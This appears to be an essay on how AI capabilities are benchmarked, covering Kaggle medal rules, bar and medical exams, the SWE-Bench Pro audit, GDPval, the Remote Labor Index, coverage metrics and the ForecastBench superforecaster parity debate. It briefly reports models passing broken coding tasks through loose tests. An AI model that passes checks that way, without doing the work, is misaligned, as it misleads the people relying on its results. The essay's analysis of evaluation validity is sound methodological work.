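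|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | Silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | Gold |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | Bronze |
| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | Silver |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | Silver |

That would be eight medals out of eight. The ranks are real, but the contests were still in progress, and stronger teams may have entered or improved later. Li and colleagues also chose the contests. CoMind could read code that other entrants had shared, as people on Kaggle do, and it improved on the best public solution in five of the eight contests. So the live results are good evidence that CoMind could compete with the people then on the leaderboard, but they don't show that replay underrates agents in general.

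You also can't tell from a live leaderboard who did the work. In March 2026, an entry built with language model agents won a Kaggle practice contest on predicting which telecom customers would leave. In a post on NVIDIA's developer blog, the winner describes guiding the agents through the process, which ended with a combination of 150 models chosen from 850. Agent use also changes the standard, because beating 90% of entrants no longer means beating 90% of unaided people.

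### Choices that remain after borrowing

Even if a replay used the original test set, researchers would still choose which attempts to count. DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes trials of agents on contests that the company hosts. The agents often submitted a version that did worse on the leaderboard than an earlier one, because they had fitted their training data too closely. DrivenData reports the final and best versions separately. A researcher running a replay could count the best version, but a live entrant is judged on its final choice. Chan and colleagues' best agent won medals in 16.9% of contests with a single attempt, but in 34.1% when one success in eight attempts was enough.

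Researchers also choose the contests. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, or six of seven contests, from one run each. The seven came from the 22 easiest MLE-bench contests, sorted by how often earlier agents had won medals. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the result isn't comparable to a score on all 75 contests.

Medals can also mislead, because Kaggle's cutoffs depend on the number of entrants. In a contest with 50 teams, the top five get gold. With 1,000 teams, only the top 12 do. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that in a set of 17 contests, 12 never produced a gold for any method, and a single contest with a small leaderboard produced more than half of all the golds. One method won gold twice as often as another, 11.8% against 5.9%, yet its average percentile on the leaderboards was 10.4 points lower. *MLE-World* therefore uses the percentile as its main measure.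 The percentile still relies on human scores from outside, but it avoids a medal rule that treats small and large contests so differently.

### Professional exams, and why a standard for people may not fit machines

Professional exams are the clearest example of a test that can measure ability well in people but not in machines, even though they seem to be ideal external standards. Experts write them, regulators set the pass marks, and the results decide who may practise.

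In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) found that this percentile matched a comparison with February candidates. Many of them failed the exam the previous July, and these repeat candidates tend to score lower. Compared with candidates from a July sitting, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays. Compared only with people who passed, it was around the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found several problems with the grading of the essays.

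GPT-4's bar exam percentiles are mainly of historical interest, because newer models have overtaken it. The exam questions and pass mark came from outside, but the "90th percentile" result also depended on which human candidates GPT-4 was compared with, and the exam did not specify that group. The essay scores were another weakness, because the exam is meant to be taken in full and OpenAI used a substitute for the official essay graders.

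Even with perfect grading, passing an exam would show less about an AI system than about a person. A medical exam can leave out most of a doctor's work because everyone who takes it has also been through medical school, where they examined patients, worked under supervision and could have been thrown out. The examiners don't need to check that a candidate would notice a patient collapsing. An AI system hasn't had that training, so a pass shows only that it can do what the exam tested.

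*Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. GPT-4 passed Japan's national medical licensing exams, but language models sometimes chose answers that the exam marks as prohibited because a doctor must never act on them. A total score can hide such answers.

Sun and colleagues also describe the British Medical Licensing Assessment, which has a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and a separate assessment of clinical and professional skills. Benchmarks typically borrow only multiple-choice questions, because a computer can mark them, and so leave out the half of the standard that is closer to the job. Sun and colleagues suggest using several formats, including simulated conversations with actors playing patients. They don't want to abandon benchmarks, but they warn against assuming that abilities defined for people will map neatly onto AI systems.

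An evaluator who borrows a professional exam should therefore ask what other skills and habits the people who pass it have, and test those separately. For doctors, these might include taking a history, admitting uncertainty and knowing when to call a colleague.

### The case for tests built for AI

If borrowed standards need this much checking, researchers might do better to write their own. OpenAI reached roughly that conclusion about coding in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026, probably May or later), its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. This successor to SWE-bench Verified has longer and more realistic tasks, drawn automatically from the history of feature changes in software projects.

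An automatic filter first examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

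Some tasks had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned. Others had instructions that left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and some had tests so loose that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI's explanation is that contributors and maintainers wrote the original descriptions, code and tests to work with each other, often over a long exchange, and never meant the tests to be a complete specification for someone who had missed the conversation. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test AI.

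OpenAI develops some of the models that the benchmark ranks, but the evidence of serious faults is strong. The engineers judged the tasks themselves before seeing the pipeline's analysis, and they found more broken tasks than the agents did. The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because no one rechecked the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

Models also passed some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may come from loose tests and others from guessing an unwritten requirement, and neither is good evidence of skill.

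Still, the audit is a better argument against carelessly converting external standards into benchmarks than against using external standards. The standard in software projects is a maintainer's decision to merge a change, usually after discussion. SWE-Bench Pro kept the description and the tests but dropped the discussion and the maintainer. In METR's comparison, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, which suggests that tests alone miss much of what maintainers consider.

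Designers of purpose-built tests can state every requirement, check that the tests cover it, and fix mistakes before anyone publishes a score. They can also target an ability that no existing activity isolates. ARC-AGI-3, for example, uses games that require learning new rules on the spot. But a test built for AI can still be unsound. The Lean benchmarks described earlier had hundreds of faults. Purpose-built tests also risk experimenter's bias, which Bellemare and colleagues chose Atari games to avoid.

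Software tests can combine the two approaches. Maintainers could write new tasks for their own projects, spelling out every requirement, and then decide whether they would merge each solution without knowing who wrote it. This would cost far more than collecting old changes automatically. The tasks would also be less independent than ordinary project work, because the maintainers would know they were writing them for AI, but the people who have to maintain the code would still decide what to merge.

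## Drawing a set of domains that represents real activity

Maintainers can judge software work well, but software is one field among hundreds. An evaluator who makes a claim about fifty fields of desk work has to justify choosing those fifty. The best justification is a sampling frame, a list from which the evaluator draws domains or tasks by a stated rule. Bellemare and colleagues used Wikipedia's list of Atari games as their sampling frame.

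Lists of human work are more thorough. The US Department of Labor maintains O\*NET, a database that describes about a thousand occupations, including duties as specific as preparing adjusting journal entries. Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, sorts its jobs into 64 categories. Both lists exist for reasons unrelated to AI. Neither includes looking after one's own children or running a household, so a sample from them can't support a claim about everything people do.

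### Top-down and bottom-up sampling

In top-down sampling, the evaluator starts with a complete list of occupations, selects some by a rule, and commissions tasks to represent each one. In bottom-up sampling, the evaluator collects work that people have already done and sorts it into categories. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) call their approach in *GDPval* top-down. Mazeika and colleagues call the Remote Labor Index bottom-up, although they used Upwork's categories to decide where to look for projects.

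Top-down sampling makes it hard to overlook a large field, because the gap is visible on the list. But someone has to write the tasks, and tasks written for a test tend to be neater than ordinary work. Bottom-up sampling starts from real jobs, but the mix of tasks depends on who is willing to share their old files.

Neither team drew its sample at random. A stricter design would randomly select occupations, with larger ones more likely to be chosen, and then randomly select duties within each. It would ask practitioners for their most recent piece of work under each duty, so that they don't pick their best work. The evaluator could then calculate a margin of error for claims about the whole sampling frame. Without random sampling, a GDPval or Remote Labor Index score describes the tasks in the set, and extending it to other work requires judgement.

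### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, went through these steps:

1. **Sectors.** They kept every sector that contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. Nine qualified, and together they make up about 76% of output.
2. **Digital occupations.** They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers. GPT-4o, a language model, then labelled each of the occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency.
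3. **Wage bills.** In each sector they took the five digital occupations with the largest total wages. This favours occupations with many workers as well as highly paid ones, so customer service representatives are in. Retail trade supplied only four, which makes 44 in all.
4. **Tasks.** People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 30 tasks for each one, or 1,320 in total, based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. At least three people reviewed each task. The median task takes an expert about four hours.
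5. **Grading.** For 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI, and ranked them. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. If ties were rare and each side won about half the time, random graders would agree 50% of the time, and 71% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. A single verdict is therefore unreliable, though each model's score averages nine comparisons per task over 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the usual chance-corrected statistics less suitable for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but Krippendorff's alpha would have suited such scores.

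The comparison was also not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The selection rules have some odd results. Private detectives appear under retail trade. The rules include concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, because they rank fifth among digital occupations in real estate, but exclude larger occupations in other sectors. Five of the 44 occupations are first-line supervisors.

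### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that people can't easily write down), personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. These exclusions affect even the occupations it includes. Registered nurses passed the 60% cut-off, but all their tasks in GDPval are computer work, so a good score in nursing is not evidence of skill at bedside care.

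Each task also gives its full context in one message, whereas people at work often have to find out what the job is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by shortening the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so its win rates are not comparable with the main results. It covered only one model, but it suggests that part of a high GDPval score depends on someone having already defined the job.

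### How the Remote Labor Index chose its projects

Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories and removed those that did not suit a standardised test.

| Reason for exclusion | Example |
|---|---|
| The work needs physical labour | Local photography |
| The job is open-ended | Long-term contractor roles |
| The work needs a team | Project management |
| The work needs contact with the client | Tutoring |
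| The work needs access to the client's live services | Testing a client's website |
| The work involves scraping websites without permission | Collecting data from sites that ban bots |
| The result takes time to show | Search engine optimisation |
| Evaluators can't open the result in a web browser | Desktop applications |
| AI could already do many of the projects | Content writing |
| The files contain personal data | Most legal work |

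The main text reports 43 remaining categories. The appendix reports 45, but its list of excluded categories would leave 46. The discrepancy is small, but it would stop anyone from reconstructing the frame exactly.

The team then advertised in each remaining category and bought samples of past work from freelancers for an average of $41 each. It collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and added some work from elsewhere. It then removed projects that had missing material, were in unsuitable formats or required human interaction, which left 240 projects in 23 categories. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The mean was 28.9 hours, close to the average for 275 completed Upwork jobs that the team checked.

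Three evaluators score each piece of AI work 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it is as good as the professional's, and 3 if it is better. The majority decides, and a 2 or a 3 counts as a success. If the professional's version has minor flaws, evaluators must forgive similar flaws in the AI's.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that their mix of projects is closer to real freelance work than earlier benchmarks, which concentrated on software, research and writing. However, they estimated the real mix by sorting the names of Upwork's categories and counting each category once. They acknowledge that the jobs themselves lean more towards software. The index therefore reflects the variety of freelance work better than the number of jobs of each kind.

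Excluding writing also lowered the scores. If writing had made up a tenth of the projects and AI had succeeded on 80% of those projects, the best score in October 2025 would have been about 10% instead of 2.5%. The same change would raise a score of 41.3% only to about 45%, so the exclusion mattered most when scores were near zero. The other exclusions may have raised scores, for example by removing projects in which a client changes the brief halfway through.

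### Scores on the two benchmarks

The table shows how results on the Remote Labor Index have changed. The figures through July 2026 come from Mazeika and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| Reported | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
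| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. A simple calculation gives Fable 5.2's 41.3% a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so its lead is far too large to be luck. But GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are only one project apart, so the gap between them could be luck.

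The rise reflects changes in the test set-up as well as better models. In 2025, agents could spend at most $30 on a project. By July 2026 they could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft before submission. The later set-up probably better reflects what a buyer could get from AI, but it makes results harder to compare over time.

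The best model in the original GDPval paper was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. AIgazine reports later figures from OpenAI of 38.8% for GPT-5, 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) also cites the 70.9% figure. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, with a rating of 1,890, and GPT-5.5 second. That rating uses a different scale, so it can't be compared with the percentages.

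GPT-5.2's scores on two benchmarks show how much the choice of domains matters. It matched or beat professionals on about 71% of GDPval comparisons and on 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both benchmarks compare AI with experienced people on paid work. But GDPval's tasks are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, with full instructions, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of animation, 3D modelling, audio and game development. The settings and graders also differed, but those differences seem unlikely to explain most of the gap. Someone who saw only one of these scores could easily have concluded that AI was about to replace office workers, or that it was nearly useless for real jobs.

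The two benchmarks also gave different results on task length. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Models still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Picking longer tasks is therefore an unreliable way to make a varied set harder.

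### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of a frame that a test reaches. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it in a formula that amounts to

c(E, T) = |φ(E)| / |P(T)|

Here E is the set of test tasks, and T is the frame, a tree that branches from broad fields down to specific ones. P(T) is the set of all paths through the tree, φ matches each task to one or more paths, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". If a frame has 40 paths and the test tasks match 10 of them, coverage is 25%.

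Suppose a small town has 100 workers in 20 occupations, grouped into five families, and someone builds a test of 100 tasks.

| Family | Occupations | Occupations tested | Workers | Test tasks | Tasks the AI passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4 | 3 | 8 | 90 | 72 |
| Office support | 5 | 1 | 30 | 8 | 4 |
| Health | 6 | 1 | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| Management | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 | – |
| Law | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | – |

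The test covers three of the five families (60%) but only five of the 20 occupations (25%). The covered families employ 86% of the workers. None of these figures reflects how many tasks each family gets. We can measure how well the mix of tasks matches the mix of workers by taking the smaller of each family's share of tasks and share of workers, then adding up the results. A perfect match would give 100%, and this test gives 8 + 8 + 2, or 18%.

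The AI passes 77 of the 100 tasks. If we weight its pass rates by the number of workers in the three covered families, its score is 53%. This is a better estimate for the town, but more than half of the weight is on two health tasks. The weighted score would be 25% if the AI failed both and 81% if it passed both. Weighting can correct an unbalanced mix of tasks, but it can't make up for missing ones.

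An evaluator should say which level of the frame a coverage figure refers to. According to its abstract, GDPval covers most O\*NET work activities for its occupations. Its 220 graded tasks cover 26 of 41 broad activities (63%), but 208 of 1,470 specific O\*NET tasks (14%). Both figures are correct, but the 14% is a better guide to how much of the work remains untested.

### What 43 agent benchmarks cover

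Wang and colleagues applied their formula to 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. Their frame was O\*NET, with 1,016 occupations in 23 job families, plus a separate tree of skills. GPT-5 matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to the frame. In a check of 90 tasks, GPT-5 and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job coverage | Skill coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
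| GDPval (graded set) | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| Remote Labor Index (public projects only) | 9 | 21.7% | 17.1% |
| SWE-bench (software faults) | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

A large benchmark can have very low coverage, as WebShop does. The job percentages match fractions of the 23 job families (47.8% is 11 of 23), so they appear to measure coverage at the broadest level, where one task can cover a whole family. Even by that generous count, the 43 benchmarks together missed ten families. The Remote Labor Index would probably have higher coverage if Wang and colleagues had been able to include its private projects.

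The benchmarks' tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields are neglected partly because some jobs are physical, but fields where most work is digital are neglected too. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve it. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3% of the examples, while architecture and engineering are 71% digital and make up 0.7%. Many tasks involve finding information or working with computers, but very few involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

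Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience. Benchmark makers favour work where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check, and a program can automatically test code but not a reorganisation plan. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because it doesn't measure how hard results are to check in each field. Benchmark makers are also often programmers who know software work best. Some may have concentrated on it because better software can speed up work in other fields, as Wang and colleagues point out.

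The study counts only benchmarks in which an agent acts in an interactive environment, so it leaves out exam-style questions on subjects such as law. Wang and colleagues say many neglected fields already have plenty of these simple tests. Those fields are therefore short of tests of longer work, which an evaluator of general ability needs most.

### Whether economic weight is the right weight

GDPval uses economic weight to choose occupations, and a benchmark could also use it to weight scores. The case for doing so is fairly strong. Government statisticians collect wage and output figures for their own purposes, so a benchmark maker can't adjust them to favour a particular system. Economic weights also keep minor activities from counting as much as major ones, and they suit anyone who wants to forecast effects on jobs.

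But "economic weight" can mean several things. The table combines the GDPval paper's figures for three of its sectors with scores for two invented systems. System X scores 70% in real estate, 30% in professional services and 50% in health care. System Y scores 30%, 70% and 50%.

| Weighting | Real estate | Professional services | Health care | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 47% | 27% | 26% | 54% | 46% |
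| Wages in the chosen occupations | 4% | 53% | 42% | 40% | 60% |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Whether domains are weighted by output or by wages can change which system scores higher. Real estate makes up 13.8% of US output, but the five occupations chosen to represent it earn only about 2% of the wages in GDPval's 44 occupations, since much of the sector's output is rent. Domains could also be weighted by number of workers. Wang and colleagues report employment and total pay separately because management carries more weight by pay and personal care carries more by number of workers.

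GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as registered nurses, whose total wages are about 180 times larger. Its average is therefore a poor estimate of the share of paid work that AI could do. Equal weighting suits a test of generality a little better, because no single occupation dominates the average.

Even with perfect economic weights, a benchmark would measure something other than generality. Wages reflect supply and demand as well as the abilities a job requires. A system that did only the work of software developers and accountants could earn a high economic score with a fairly narrow range of skills. Heavily weighted occupations may require similar skills, so GDPval's five kinds of supervisor may not provide five separate pieces of evidence. Economic weights also exclude unpaid activities.

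AI also affects prices. If a system learns to translate cheaply, spending on translation may fall, and a benchmark with up-to-date weights would then give less credit for translation because AI had become good at it. Fixing the weights at a past date avoids this, but they become less accurate as the economy changes.

Economic data therefore seem more useful for listing candidate fields than for combining scores. They can show that a proposed set omits a large field such as management. To support a claim about generality, the evaluator should choose fields that differ from each other and test enough tasks in each. For readers who care mainly about the labour market, the evaluator can also report a total weighted by output or wages alongside the results for each field, as long as the report states the weights.

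### Asking workers what they want automated

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to economic weighting for a different reason. They think it encourages developers to build replacements for workers, and they would rather measure whether AI can do the parts of a job that workers want to hand over. Their approach comes from WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to do each of their duties.

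Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3 out of 5 and ranked them by total wages. Within each occupation, they kept duties that workers rated above 3 and that a computer-based test could cover. Experts then helped build 130 tasks in 35 occupations.

This change of frame leads to different tasks. Reporters most wanted help with checking facts against source material. In GDPval's example task for reporters, the agent has to produce an edited article from a packet of sources already assembled. In JobBench's, it has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where readings exceeded the limits, and produce material for a story. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in the paper, 45.9%, though newer models have since replaced it.

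Workers' preferences are useful for building tools that people will welcome, but they are a weaker basis for a claim about general ability, because people may want to keep the most skilled and varied parts of their jobs. A system could do everything workers wanted to hand over and still be unable to do the rest. Workers' wishes may also differ from those of their clients. A patient might want a machine to double-check a diagnosis even if the doctor would rather it didn't.

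JobBench also filters its tasks in a way that affects its scores. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agents' combined attempts met more than 90% of its marking criteria. This removes tasks with impossible or badly written criteria, but it also removes sound tasks that were too hard for all the agents they tried. Mazeika and colleagues did roughly the opposite when they dropped writing because AI could already do much of it. In both cases, the abilities of current AI systems influenced what counted as representative work. Evaluators can avoid this by basing their exclusion rules on the work itself and fixing them before running any system on the candidate tasks. If a task then looks impossible, a practitioner who has not seen the AI results can try it and judge whether the task is flawed.

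## Setting the human comparison

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare an AI's work with an experienced person's, which makes their percentages meaningful. A score alone rarely is, because a system that gets 10% on a test might be doing badly or might be ahead of every specialist. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for evaluators from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends human baselines for this reason and adds that they should be statistically robust.

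### The choices behind a baseline

"Human performance" depends on at least eight choices.

| Choice | How it can move the result |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | Novices set a lower bar than experts |
| How many | In a small group, one unusually good or bad participant can shift the figure |
| How researchers pick them | Volunteers may be keener than typical practitioners |
| Time | A rushed expert can look like a novice |
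| Tools | Web search or an AI assistant can raise human scores |
| Incentives | A flat fee gives people little reason to check an answer twice |
| One person or a combined group | A group's median usually beats most of its members |
| Date | People's tools and methods improve, so an old figure may be too low |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, covers the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications and recruitment, and their time, resources and incentives. Under the standard, a company's report on a model has to include the human baseline even if the benchmark's paper already gave it, so that readers can find the evidence in one place.

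The right comparison group depends on the claim. In a hypothetical example from the standard, novices with a science degree score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real lab work, but the evaluator would need harder tests to find out whether a higher-scoring model has it.

A human comparison depends on the test conditions as well as the people tested. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Firestone's 2020 argument that if a person and a system take a test under different conditions, the conditions may explain the gap between them.

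### How ForecastBench gathers and scores questions

Forecasting avoids a common argument about the answers, because later events determine them and nobody can know them in advance. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that uses this property, so most of the disagreement about it has concerned the human comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench. Its software collects questions from outside sources every night and draws a new set every two weeks. Half of each set consists of market questions, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. These come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or submit predictions. The other half consists of dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots over a given 30 days than its recent average. The software writes these by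 filling in a template from a database. Forecasters give predictions for up to eight dates on a dataset question, from a week to ten years ahead, but only one prediction on a market question.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast on a yes-or-no question:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

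The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has shown results on a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

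Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The index converts an average Brier score of 0.09 to 70. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but Kučinskas and colleagues soon withdrew a claim that it gives them the same strict incentive to forecast honestly.

### The people in the 2024 baseline

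FRI collected its human forecasts in July 2024. The expert group was 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Each got 20 randomly chosen questions from a set of 200. They worked individually for about half of the nine-day survey, then saw one another's forecasts, discussed them and could answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average.

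The other group was 500 members of the public, recruited through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Each person had an hour to answer 20 questions. Each group's baseline was its median forecast.

Superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122, where lower is better. The model was level with the public but clearly behind the superforecasters. Giving the public a whole day might also have changed its comparison with the model.

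These early figures included market questions whose outcomes were still unknown. Karger and colleagues scored those against the site's latest crowd forecast, a method that rewards forecasters for agreeing with the crowd.

### The parity statement of July 2026

AI systems kept entering new rounds, but the superforecasters did not. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison relied on an adjustment for difficulty. For a market question, the adjustment subtracts the market price's own score. On the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. Bastani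 and colleagues extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. A system from Cassi AI led the AI entries and was the first publicly named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Entrants can use any tools, and Cassi's system searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models.

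FRI tested whether each leading system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. By the usual standard of 0.05, none of these differences was statistically significant.

A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, though, because with only a few questions a test would fail to distinguish almost any two forecasters. A stronger test would set a margin beforehand, such as 0.01 on the Brier score, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. FRI's word "likely" is reasonable, and FRI cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and that the intervals fit parity better than an AI lead.

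FRI also reported that 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had dismissed an earlier lead on that board as noise because three of four Google DeepMind models had slipped back within weeks. Noise is a less convincing explanation for 17 entries.

### Good Judgment's objections

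Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. *Not So Fast*, its reply to FRI, makes several objections of varying strength.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared improving AI systems with a human baseline fixed in 2024, but people's methods have changed since then. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information. A new baseline would have to specify whether forecasters may use AI. Allowing it would test whether people still add anything to AI, while forbidding it would compare AI with people working in a way that many of them have given up.

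Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although research from its own project found that teams beat individuals. The superforecasters could in fact discuss questions in the second half of the exercise, but about eight of them answered each question, whereas Good Judgment uses at least 16 on a basic job. It also complains that they had little chance to update as news arrived. The AI systems were likewise limited to one forecast per market question, but this may have hurt the superforecasters more if updating is one of their strengths.

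Another objection, from Good Judgment, is that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. FRI values market questions because they often require judgement about one-off events, so a lead on them is a little less impressive than it sounds.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on past US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and superforecasters did better. The test covered few events because the Federal Reserve schedules only eight such decisions a year. But it raises the question, as ForecastBench does, of how much the AI systems' forecasts added to the information in the market price.

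### Whether copying the market explains the scores

For each market question, forecasters see the price from ten days before the deadline. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies roughly a 36% chance. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

In August, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged.

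| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | Brier Index, 11 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the price shown | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the deadline | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. FRI runs its own models with and without the price. Without the price, they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying the price exactly.

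Copying alone can't explain Cassi's high score, even if its system looked up the latest price. Dominus gives uncorrected p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters, and argues that skipping the correction is fair because other people had already singled out these two. That holds for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as a baseline in 2024, but it is less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it already topped the same leaderboard.

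Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is also tiny, at 0.0047, while the 95% interval for each is about 0.034 wide. The superforecasters may well have had the price too, since it was in their question set and some of their written explanations refer to it. They were probably better than the market as well. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Alaska was undecided at the time, but they would have led whoever won. One election night is a small test, and no AI system took part.

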